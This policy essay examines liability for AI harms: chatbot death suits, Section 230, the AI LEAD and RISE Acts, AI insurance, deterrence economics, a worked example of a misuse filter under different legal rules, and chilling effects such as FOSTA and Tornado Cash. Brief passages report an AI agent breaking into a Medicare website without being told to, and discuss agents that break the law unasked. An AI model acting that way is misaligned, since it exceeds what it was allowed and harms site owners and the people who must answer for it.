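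Social media companies can invoke Section 230 more easily than a company whose own model wrote the messages, because they can argue that the content came from other people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Meta's and Google's platforms had harmed her mental health. Meta responded that she was addicted to other people's content and that Section 230 therefore barred her claim (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

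Even a company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to spend more on it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's rejection of the defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services will face long and costly litigation before they can get lawsuits dismissed. This could push small deployers to settle weak claims. The ruling governs appeals in federal courts, so it does not control the San Francisco cases.

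### Two bills in Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would give American developers very different incentives. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the RISE Act in June. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act in September. Neither appears to have become law.

| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Makes AI systems products under a federal liability law | Protects developers from some civil suits |
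| Who benefits | People harmed by AI systems | Developers whose tools professionals use for clients |
| What the developer must do | Design with reasonable care, give adequate warnings and avoid unreasonably dangerous defects | Publish and update technical documentation, and explain the tool's limits |
| Important limits | A deployer takes on a developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it | No protection for recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct |

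The AI LEAD Act would settle the dispute over whether software is a product and let victims, states and the US attorney general sue in federal court. It would also stop companies from using their terms of service to waive liability. States could keep stronger protections.

The RISE Act would cover only AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who can check a tool's answer before a client relies on it. If a doctor used an AI tool that missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor, but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions. The bill would not have protected OpenAI from the suit by Adam Raine's parents, because Adam was a teenager using a consumer chatbot.

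Congress could combine the two approaches by making developers liable for consumer products and protecting them when a properly informed professional makes the final decision. But a busy doctor may be no better at catching rare errors than Uber's test driver was, and publishing a model's limits does not make the model safer.

### Could Washington override the states?

The American death suits rely mostly on state law, so a broad federal law could end them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then drafted an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws but reportedly put it on hold, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025). President Trump signed a similar order in December 2025.

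Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reported that the Justice Department later joined xAI in challenging Colorado's AI law in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state's negligence or product liability law. That would take an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override as of early December 2026.

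Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It proposes a federal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, which would require companies to run safety tests and publish the results. The duty would also help claimants in court, because a company that had skipped a required test would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

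### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business insurance policies often do not mention AI, so a company may not know whether it is covered until someone sues. Insurers have begun to remove that uncertainty, often by excluding the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to claims connected with almost any use of AI. A design studio with that exclusion could lose cover for a claim over a faulty contract because an employee used a chatbot to write it.

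Insurers worry most about one flaw producing thousands of claims at once. Suppose 500 companies use the same model, and each has a one-in-200 chance a year of causing a $20 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer covering all 500 can expect two or three claims a year, costing about $50 million. But if one faulty update causes a loss at every company, the insurer could face 500 claims totaling $10 billion, more than premiums based on the average year would cover.

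Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay out if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Its specialists assess the model first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These insurers can charge less for a system that passes demanding tests, which gives deployers a reason to choose it. But they have little claims history on which to base their prices, and the chatbot death suits have not yet produced enough verdicts to show what such a claim costs.

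## Which penalties deter misuse and which lead firms to invest in safety

A damages award or a higher insurance premium can lead an AI company to spend more on safeguards, but neither deters the person who misuses its product. A prison sentence for that person gives the company no legal reason to change anything. Legislators can use both kinds of penalty, and people disagree mainly about which to rely on more.

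### Punish users, charge developers or divide the duties

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, wants the law to focus on harmful use. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who injures someone with a hammer, but it has no special rules for making hammers. Perault argues that rules on model development would favour large companies with many lawyers and would not affect whether a fraudster is convicted. He wants governments to train prosecutors to handle AI cases instead.

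The firm would ask more of companies than the hammer comparison suggests. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from a16z, lists "Punish harmful uses of AI" first, but the firm would also let victims keep bringing civil claims and require AI services to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. In negligence cases, it wants judges to consider a company's good-faith safeguards, allowing for the company's size.

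The comparison to a hammer manufacturer fits the developer of an open-weight model much better than a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers. The manufacturer cannot see or stop individual blows, but the chatbot company can filter every request.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) goes further in protecting developers. It would shield those that joined a system of private governance from civil claims over users' misuse, although they would still have to obey statutes such as consumer protection laws. A weaker version would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise. Under the full shield, any incentive to install safeguards would have to come from the private standards or from statutes.

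Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to pay for the harm their systems cause. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI with dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must compensate the injured even if they took reasonable precautions. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current American law falls short because victims usually have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages. Weil's plan in early 2026 combined strict liability with compulsory insurance that increased with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Punitive damages would deal with risks too large to insure. Courts could award them after a smaller accident that exposed the same danger, since they cannot collect from a company that a disaster has destroyed.

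Some scholars have argued that civil liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly. The paper is mainly about catastrophes, so Weil's argument does not automatically apply to a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague.

A more dispersed approach would give each party duties that match what it controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accidents to argue that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will probably do too little to prevent it. For example, a human supervisor who approves an AI agent's final step may be liable, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not. Uber's test driver was in a similar position.

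Colorado has adopted this approach for one type of claim. When an automated system contributes to a discriminatory decision, the state's 2026 law divides responsibility between developers and deployers based on their relative fault, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

### The chance of being caught

The case for punishing users rests on deterrence. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treats crime as an ordinary choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. By Becker's count, the American authorities spent about $500 on police and courts for each reported major felony in 1965, and about $2,000 for each arrest. Catching every offender would cost more than it was worth, so the aim should be to minimise the combined cost of crime, enforcement and punishment.

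A 10% chance of a $5,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine both have an expected penalty of $500. If people responded only to the expected penalty, the government should choose the larger fine, because police would have to catch only a tenth as many offenders.

Real offenders don't seem to behave that way. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of what follows. He relies most on five studies:

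- In a randomised trial, the immediate threat of a short spell in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines.
- California threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
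- Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and faced adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men thought jail for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more likely once they reached adulthood in the eyes of the law, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

Punishment still matters, since the threat of jail did get people to pay their fines. But lengthening an already long sentence seems to add little deterrence. One reason is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, as the US Justice Department's research agency points out in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). Another is that people can lose their jobs and friends over an arrest, whatever the court later decides.

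None of the five studies concerns online crime, where offenders at home never see a police officer. The general finding still suggests that South Korea will gain little from raising its maximum sentence for deepfakes while its police often cannot identify the suspect. Giving police better access to account records, which deployers can keep even if they block nothing, would probably deter more people, especially teenagers who expect to stay anonymous and would dread their parents and school finding out.

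### Defendants who cannot pay

Making companies pay for harm gives them enough reason to take care only if they have the assets to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Liability of $100,000 is no worse for that person than liability of $30,000, so they take too little care and may do things that are too dangerous.

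The choice between strict liability and negligence matters for such defendants. Suppose a small app company has $1 million in assets and a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm. A $90,000 safeguard would reduce the chance to 2%, preventing $800,000 of expected harm, so society should want the company to buy it.

Under strict liability, the company can lose at most its $1 million in assets. The safeguard reduces its expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000, but the company does not buy it because the $80,000 saving is less than the price. If negligence is the rule and courts consider the safeguard reasonable care, buying it removes the liability altogether. The company then saves the whole $100,000, which is more than the price, so it buys the safeguard. With only $500,000 in assets, it would not buy the safeguard under either rule.

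Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have often treated being unable to pay and being hard to find as one problem, although they are different. Higher fines can make up for a low chance of catching a wealthy operator who hides behind several web addresses, but they make no difference to a teenager with no money, or to a company like Character.AI once its debts exceed its assets.

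Shavell considers several remedies. Prison can deter people who have no assets, but it is expensive for the state. Requiring a minimum level of assets would exclude careful small companies along with careless ones. Legislators could extend liability from a party with few assets to a wealthier one that has some control over it, such as a parent company. This would matter for AI because people can set up a company just to hold the risk. In a discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one reader predicted that individuals who run models would do this.

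Compulsory insurance gives a company a reason to be careful if insurers can observe its precautions and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, the company may take less care than it would uninsured, because the insurer pays for its mistakes.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects insurance to reduce harm most in catastrophes that mainly affect people other than the company's customers. Bystanders, unlike customers, cannot punish a company for an unreliable product by leaving. Trout recommends requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer of its own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

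### Businesses that can refuse to help

When a user is poor or hidden, the law can also act through a business that the user needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines whether making such businesses liable is practical and affordable. Accountants and lawyers are the traditional gatekeepers, but an AI developer can play the same role if its customers have to send their requests to its servers.

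*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that gatekeeper liability supplements direct punishment and makes sense only if the combination deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives. Having two app stores check for nudification apps can be a cheap way to limit access if most people find the apps there. If users switch to websites, the stores bear the cost of checking and victims gain little.

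### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people want to misuse one developer's model, and each misuse would cause $5,000 of harm, or $50 million in total. If criminal penalties deter half of these people, the other 5,000 still cause $25 million of harm.

The developer could install a $10 million filter that blocks 80% of the remaining misuse. It would stop 4,000 cases and prevent $20 million of harm, twice its cost. But if only users can be punished, the developer bears none of the $25 million of harm from that misuse, so liability gives it no reason to install the filter. It might still do so to protect its reputation, which may be why X restricted Grok.

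Now suppose that 60% of the blocked users switch to an open-weight model with no filter. Of the 4,000 cases that the filter blocks, 2,400 happen anyway and cause $12 million of harm. The filter prevents only the other 1,600 cases, or $8 million of harm, which is less than the filter costs.

A developer that has to pay for harm done through its own system would still install the filter. Its liability would fall from $25 million to $5 million because it would not be liable for what its former users do with someone else's model. Liability can therefore make a safeguard profitable for the developer even when most of the harm has only moved elsewhere.

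With these figures, the filter is worth its cost to society only if fewer than half of the blocked users switch. The result also depends on how much harm the substitute does. If the open-weight model produced less convincing images that did half as much damage, the 2,400 switchers would cause $6 million of harm instead of $12 million. The filter would then prevent $14 million of harm, enough to make it worthwhile again. But the crude composites in South Korean cases show that an unconvincing picture can still humiliate someone.

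Switching also weakens the penalties on users, because a model run on a home computer leaves no records with a company. Suppose offenders face a $10,000 fine, with a one-in-20 chance of being caught on the developer's service and a one-in-200 chance at home. The expected penalty falls from $500 to $50. Some of the 5,000 people the law had deterred might then decide to take the risk.

### The same filter under different rules

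The table shows what the developer would pay under each rule, including the cost of the filter. It assumes that every victim sues successfully and that the developer can pay in full.

| Rule | Without the filter | With the filter | Legal reason to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users are liable | $0 | $10 million | None |
| Strict liability | $25 million | $15 million | Saves $10 million |
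| Negligence, if courts expect a filter | $25 million | $10 million | Saves $15 million |
| Negligence, if courts do not expect a filter | $0 | $10 million | None |
| Crime requiring purpose | $0 | $10 million | None |

Strict liability does not require a court to decide which filter is good enough, and it gives the developer a reason to keep improving its filter. Suppose a $2 million upgrade would block half of the 1,000 misuses that get through. A strictly liable developer would buy it because it would save $2.5 million in liability. Under negligence, a developer that already met the legal standard would save nothing by upgrading and might wait until courts raised the standard.

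But the incentive weakens quickly if victims do not sue. If only half of them sued, the original filter would save the strictly liable developer $10 million, the same as its cost. If a quarter sued, it would save $5 million and the developer would not install it. This is a serious weakness because many victims of sexual deepfakes never learn which tool the offender used. Courts could offset this by awarding more than the actual harm in the cases that reach them.

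A negligence rule gives the developer the strongest reason to install the filter, provided courts expect one. If it installs one, victims of the remaining 1,000 misuses would receive nothing from the developer and would have to pursue the users. A negligence rule could also avoid wasteful spending when users can easily switch. A court might decide that a reasonable company would not spend $10 million on a filter that actually prevents $8 million of harm, but it would need to know how many users would switch.

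A reader of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that strict liability also removes a company's legal reason to avoid testing. The company pays for the harm whether or not it tested, so it might as well find out how to reduce it.

A crime that requires purpose does not affect the developer's decision, because the developer does not want anyone to misuse its model. It targets businesses that want misuse. AlienChat's owners could have avoided prison by not writing instructions that invited the unlawful output. They would have lost customers, but they would not have had to spend $10 million. Prosecutors can use such crimes to deter services built for misuse without reaching careless general-purpose companies.

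*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes removing this protection by holding whoever deploys a model criminally liable for what it does, as if the deployer had done it. For crimes that require intent, the court would look for intent in the AI. One objector accepted paying the medical bills if their dog bit someone, but not being treated as if they had bitten the victim on purpose. The proposer replied that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. But American prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee, which weakens this reply.

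It is also unclear what criminal law would add for a large company. The proposer expects punishment to be mostly fines, which a company would weigh against the cost of safeguards much as it weighs damages. In the example, a $25 million fine gives the developer the same financial incentive as $25 million in damages, so criminal law would add mainly the stigma of a conviction.

### When misuse moves elsewhere

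The 60% in the example is an assumption, and there is little evidence on how many blocked users switch to open-weight or foreign models. The closest evidence in the earlier cases is the modest rise in requests for sexual deepfakes on 4chan after the MrDeepfakes forum closed, but that rise does not show which models people used.

Switching is probably easier for some users than others. Someone who wants a single fake picture may give up after a refusal instead of learning to install a model, but someone who sells hundreds has more to gain from learning. A filter could therefore stop many casual users and still leave the most harmful ones active.

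Open-weight and foreign models also need different responses. A foreign service that runs its own model needs a web address and usually a way to take payment, so the authorities can try to block it or cut off its income. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs neither, so the developer has to make the model safer before releasing it.

Making whoever runs the model liable does not solve this problem. A person who runs DeepSeek at home would be responsible for what it did, but a person who deliberately uses it to commit a crime is already responsible. The proposal would change more in cases where an agent breaks the law without being asked, because the person running it could no longer use a lack of criminal intent as a defense.

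Another suggestion from the same discussion is to ban a model temporarily after it commits a serious crime. Large computing providers would have to check whether customers were running it or a closely related model. These checks could affect businesses that rent computing power, but not a person with a powerful enough computer at home. Another reader objected that the ban would also punish companies that had built harmless products on the model.

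Courts could deal with substitution by asking what the user would have done if the developer had refused. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it says ChatGPT gave the accused Florida gunman facts that were widely available. In the example, the developer would pay only for users who would have given up after a refusal. The filter would then save the developer $8 million, equal to the harm it prevents, and the developer would not buy it.

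This gives the right incentive to a single company but would be dangerous as a rule for the whole industry. If five developers all sold unfiltered models, each could say that its users would otherwise have gone to the other four, and none would have to pay. If all five installed filters, users would have far fewer alternatives, so the number who switch depends partly on the law itself. Rules that cover all the major services at once, as the EU's ban on nudification does, should prevent more harm than a lawsuit against one of them.

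### Sharing the bill along the supply chain

Dividing liability also reduces each company's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose courts always made the developer in the example pay 40% of the harm and an app company the other 60%. The developer would not buy the filter because it would save only $8 million, even though the two companies together would save $20 million. At the 33% share that a jury gave Tesla, the developer would save $6.6 million. Punitive damages could make up the difference, as could a rule that increased a company's share if it had left out an obvious safeguard. The ability to adjust shares in this way is one advantage of dividing responsibility by fault rather than by fixed percentages.

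The app company could also agree to pay the developer extra for a safer model. Tsoy (2026) studies this possibility in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the paper's mathematical model, one developer supplies several competing companies, which bear the cost when something goes wrong. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each company over its fee. The companies can add their own safety training.

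In simplified form, a company chooses its total amount of safety training data, N, to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of the data:

Ab/N^β + λN

Here b is the extra cost of accidents that more training could reduce, β is how quickly training reduces them, A is how strongly costs affect the company's profits, and λ is the price of data. The company keeps adding data until one more unit costs as much as it saves:

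N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If β is 1 and larger fines double b, N increases by about 41% and the accident rate falls by about 29%. Larger fines therefore reduce accidents in this model, but with diminishing returns. They also reduce profits, so very large fines could lead companies to stop using AI or the developer to leave the market.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because its work makes every customer's product safer but it can recover only part of the benefit through fees. Making the developer liable for accidents changes little in the model, because the developer can pass the cost on to its customers.

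That result is useful when a developer sells to businesses but less relevant to deliberate misuse. A deepfake victim has no contract with the developer and cannot pay it for a better filter, and the offender will not. The model also leaves out catastrophes, assumes perfect enforcement of safety rules, and includes no open-weight competitor that customers could switch to.

Companies that use AI can also respond to liability by using it less. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a rule that makes doctors liable if they treat a disadvantaged patient wrongly after relying on an AI tool that works less well for such patients. The rule can lead doctors to use AI less for those patients, even when they would use the same tool for others.

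### How the earlier cases compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the earlier cases. The last column shows how easily the wrongdoer could get the same result another way.

| Case | Who faces a penalty | Chance of detection | Ability to pay | Control over safeguards | Ease of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean deepfakes | Users | Low if the account is anonymous | Low; many are teenagers | None | High |
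| Nudification apps | Suppliers | High for the app, lower for its owner | Often out of reach | High | High |
| Grok | Developer and deployer, if cases succeed | High; the images were public | High | Very high | Moderate; few tools offer X's audience |
| AlienChat | Deployer's staff | High after users complained | Moderate | High over instructions, none over training | High |
| ChatGPT and the Florida shooting | Accused gunman; possibly the developer | High; investigators have the chats | High for the developer | High for the developer | High for public facts |
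| Medicare break-in | Nobody so far | Moderate; the developer took weeks to find it | High | Very high | None; nobody wanted the break-in |
| Drones | Pilots | Low without Remote ID | Varies | Low | Moderate |
| Uber's fatal crash | Test driver | High; a camera filmed her | Probably low | Low, apart from watching the road | None; nobody wanted the crash |
| Chicago gun dealers | Dealers | High in undercover stings | Moderate | High; they can refuse a sale | Moderate; older and stolen guns |

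The companies with the most control over safeguards are usually also the easiest to find and the most able to pay. This supports making them bear some of the cost, but how much harm that prevents depends on whether users can switch to another tool. When an AI agent breaks into a website without being told to, better containment prevents the harm outright, because no criminal is there to try another tool. Blocking requests for fake nudes prevents less harm, because some users will switch. Developer liability therefore has a stronger economic justification for accidents and break-ins that no one ordered than for deliberate misuse, although public debate about deepfakes and shootings tends to focus on misuse.

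Grok falls between these extremes. Users could make similar pictures with other image generators, but they could not easily have them posted publicly as a reply to the woman pictured. A safeguard on X could prevent that added humiliation even if every blocked user made the pictures elsewhere.

### Has liability changed what companies spend?

There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 that legal liability has changed how much AI companies spend on safety. Recent economic work is largely theoretical, so it can show how a company should respond to a penalty but doesn't measure how much OpenAI or xAI spent because of one.

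The earlier cases offer some indirect evidence that companies change their behaviour to fit the law closely. X blocked revealing edits of real people where they were illegal, and some Chinese companies reportedly strengthened their filters after the AlienChat convictions. But X was also under pressure from regulators and the public, and neither case shows how much the companies spent. Tightening a filter may cost very little, so a company can respond to liability without noticeably increasing its safety budget.

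*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that liability can also lead companies and insurers to favor lawyers over safety engineers as they try to limit their legal risk. They may then keep the findings of an investigation secret so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence, which prevents other companies from learning from the mistake. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance. Mandatory disclosure would make the findings harder to hide, and companies could share them more safely through an anonymous reporting system.

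Europe will provide a better test in December 2026, when its new product liability rules and its ban on nudification systems start to apply. Researchers could send the same requests to the same models from Europe and elsewhere, before and after these laws take effect, and compare how often the models refuse. They would miss part of the effect if companies applied the European safeguards worldwide, and they would need a separate study to find out where the blocked users went.

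## Lawful work that liability discourages

A company that fears liability may buy a better filter, but it may also refuse lawful requests or cancel a useful product. A novelist may stop asking a chatbot how a poison works because she fears someone will report her. An intermediary such as a photo-sharing site may delete a woman's picture of her mastectomy scar because that is cheaper than paying someone to decide whether it is an intimate image. A developer may keep a model private, or release it everywhere except in the country with the strictest law.

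### Telling a chilling effect from a complaint

Companies routinely predict chilling effects when legislators propose to regulate them, and they lose nothing by doing so. Their claims are more convincing when they give up something they would rather keep. The best evidence compares activity that a law covers with similar activity that it doesn't, before and after the law changes. Researchers also have to check that the lost activity was lawful and did not move to another service.

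Meta provides a partial example. In 2024 it said it would withhold its next models for both images and text from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. It released them elsewhere under a licence that excluded European companies. This is better evidence than a lobbyist's warning because Meta gave up potential users. But its dispute with European regulators was largely about training on personal data, not punishment for users' crimes, and the decision may also have been a bargaining tactic.

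### FOSTA and the websites that closed

The best-documented case of criminal risk for intermediaries comes from the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which took effect in the United States on 11 April 2018. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. FOSTA also removed Section 230's protection against some state prosecutions and civil suits.

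Craigslist closed its American personals on 23 March, two days after Congress passed the bill and before it became law. Commercial sex advertisements dominated the section, but people also used it to look for dates. Reddit banned several forums about escorts in the same week. VerifyHim, a tool that sex workers used to check new clients, disappeared after the law passed.

Federal agents seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA took effect, and prosecutors relied on older laws, although people often blame the closure on FOSTA too.

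Prosecutors then hardly used the new offence. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) counts at least 11 federal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who ran commercial sex platforms, and only one included the FOSTA charge. Justice Department officials explained that the law was new and that they already had other charges that worked, mainly racketeering and money laundering. By March 2021 no victim had received restitution or damages under the new offence. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, a GAO official said it might be premature to call the law useless to the police after three years.

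The one case was against Wilhan Martono, who owned CityXGuide, a leading source of advertisements for trafficking victims. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas (2022), he pleaded guilty in August 2021, was sentenced to more than eight years in prison and had to forfeit over $15 million.

Craigslist closed its personals more than two years before prosecutors first used the law, so the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how much lawful work a law discourages. The law required intent, but that did not reassure the company. "Facilitate" is vague, and even a weak claim can be expensive to defend against. The personals were also free, so Craigslist lost little by closing them, but its users lost a service they valued. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that the offence covers only conduct that amounts to aiding and abetting, but by then the personals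 had been closed for more than five years.

### Did FOSTA harm sex workers?

*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) examined how the closure of Backpage and the Craigslist personals affected 153 American cities. If the closures affected crime, the change should have been largest where people had used the two sites most. The study found no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Within six months, increased advertising on other sites had nearly made up for the loss, and roughly 75% of the increase went to sites outside US jurisdiction.

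These results support neither the prediction by FOSTA's supporters that trafficking would fall nor the prediction by its opponents that violence would rise against women who could no longer screen their clients. But the police data on rape and homicide does not identify sex workers, so a serious change in their safety could be hard to see in figures for the whole population. The trafficking data is also incomplete.

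Research on the opening of such sites gives more support to the opponents. *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024) compares cities that got Craigslist's erotic section at different times. It estimates that the section reduced killings of women by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%, perhaps because sex workers could meet clients indoors and screen them first. Both studies could be right, because the section gave many sex workers their first way to find and check clients online, whereas in 2018 they could move to other websites.

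Surveys of sex workers describe losses that crime statistics would miss. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) includes an online survey with 98 responses, in which 72.5% reported greater economic instability since April 2018 and about 81% had difficulty advertising. Many were unsure what they could safely post. The 38 street-based workers in a second survey did not feel the same immediate effects. *Latest Linkwrap on FOSTA's Aftermath* (Goldman, 2019) cites a 2018 survey by COYOTE-RI, a sex workers' group, in which the share who screened clients fell from 92% to 63%, and 60% said they had taken less safe clients to make ends meet.

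The people who felt most affected were probably the most likely to answer the surveys, and Blunt and Wolf acknowledge that their sample is not representative. The surveys also cannot separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the seizure of Backpage, and GAO considers it impossible to trace changes in the market to one or the other.

Selling sex is illegal in most of the United States, so some of the lost activity was not lawful. New Zealand is a clearer example because it has decriminalised sex work. Tichenor (2020) concludes in *I've Never Been So Exploited* that the American law left sex workers in Auckland less financially secure and with less control over their working conditions. An AI company that applies one cautious policy worldwide could affect lawful users abroad in the same way.

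### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a service that pools many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily link a withdrawal to its depositor. Some people use mixers to keep lawful payments private, and thieves use them to hide stolen funds. The core of Tornado Cash was open-source software that ran on a public blockchain.

US agents arrested Roman Storm, one of the three founders of Tornado Cash, in August 2023. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business* (2025).

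Prosecutors relied on more than the code Storm had written. They said he and his partners paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profits. They also said he kept transmitting money from one large theft after the FBI had publicly attributed it to North Korean hackers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds*. He was convicted on a count that carries up to five years in prison.

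Two weeks after the verdict, the Justice Department tried to reassure other programmers. In *Remarks at the American Innovation Project Summit* (2025), Galeotti said the department's view is that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Someone who contributes to an open-source project without specifically intending to help a criminal is not liable. The department would also stop approving new money transmitting charges of one type if the software was truly decentralised, only automated transfers between users, and gave no third party custody or control of users' money. Prosecutors could still bring other charges if they had evidence of criminal intent.

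Storm's case continued after the speech. Prosecutors asked to retry him on the two unresolved charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison, and the judge has set the trial for 26 April 2027. By late August 2026 she had not ruled on his request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). His lawyers also cite the Supreme Court's decision that Cox was not liable for its customers' music piracy. That argument is weaker if jurors believe Storm knew about particular thefts and kept profiting.

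The DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, warned that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code others misuse, as Crypto Valley Journal reported. This overstates the danger, because much of the evidence concerned running a business. It is also a prediction, and a better test would be whether contributions to privacy software fell after Storm's arrest relative to contributions to other open-source financial software. In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill to protect developers from prosecution.

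A developer that only publishes an open-weight model looks like the open-source contributor in Galeotti's speech. If it also runs a paid service on that model and keeps serving a customer whom police have identified as a criminal, it looks more like Storm as prosecutors described him. Even a developer that expects to win might reasonably fear being prosecuted, because Storm's second trial will come more than three and a half years after his arrest.

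### When testing a model is itself a crime

A developer would normally test whether its image model can produce sexual abuse images of children by prompting it for one and looking at the result. In the United Kingdom, making such an image is a crime even if the maker only wants to prevent others from doing so. A cautious developer therefore has to rely on indirect checks, such as searching the training data for abuse material or testing whether the model can draw naked adults. These checks may miss a model's ability to produce abuse images by combining things it learned separately.

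The ban on abuse-image generators also puts researchers at risk, because a charity that downloads an offender's model to study it would possess an illegal tool. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses this with a "technology testing defence". Ministers can permit relevant organisations to possess these generators for an appropriate purpose, such as studying the generators' capabilities in order to prevent future crimes. When the government proposed authorised testing in November 2025, it said AI developers and child protection charities could use it to check models before release.

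Authorisation makes it hard for an offender caught with a model to pretend he was doing research. But nobody benefits until ministers act, and they may choose only large companies and established charities. A university researcher or a small open-source group might still not know whether their work is legal. The defence also permits testing without requiring it.

### Free-speech challenges in the United States

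The First Amendment makes it difficult for American legislators to ban speech because of its content, even false speech. Courts have therefore struck down some state laws on political deepfakes. In August 2025 federal judge John Mendez struck down two Californian laws in a case brought by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert. Mendez found that the law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content conflicted with Section 230, and that the law restricting people who distributed such content violated the First Amendment. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down a similar state law after a challenge by the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

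Laws on sexual deepfakes have a better chance of being upheld. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld bans on sharing real intimate pictures without consent, largely because these pictures invade privacy and contribute little to public debate. A defendant could argue that the privacy reasoning does not apply to a deepfake because it reveals nothing true about the woman's body. But a deepfake still uses her identity to humiliate her, and the harm hardly depends on whether viewers are seeing her real body. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's exclusion for matters of public concern should also help prosecutors defend the Act.

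Banning private creation or possession is riskier. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home. The images depicted no real child, and the Supreme Court has protected the private possession of obscene material since 1969. The judge allowed charges of producing the images and sending them to a minor to proceed, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. An American version of England's creation offence would probably face a similar challenge, although the state could point to an identifiable victim.

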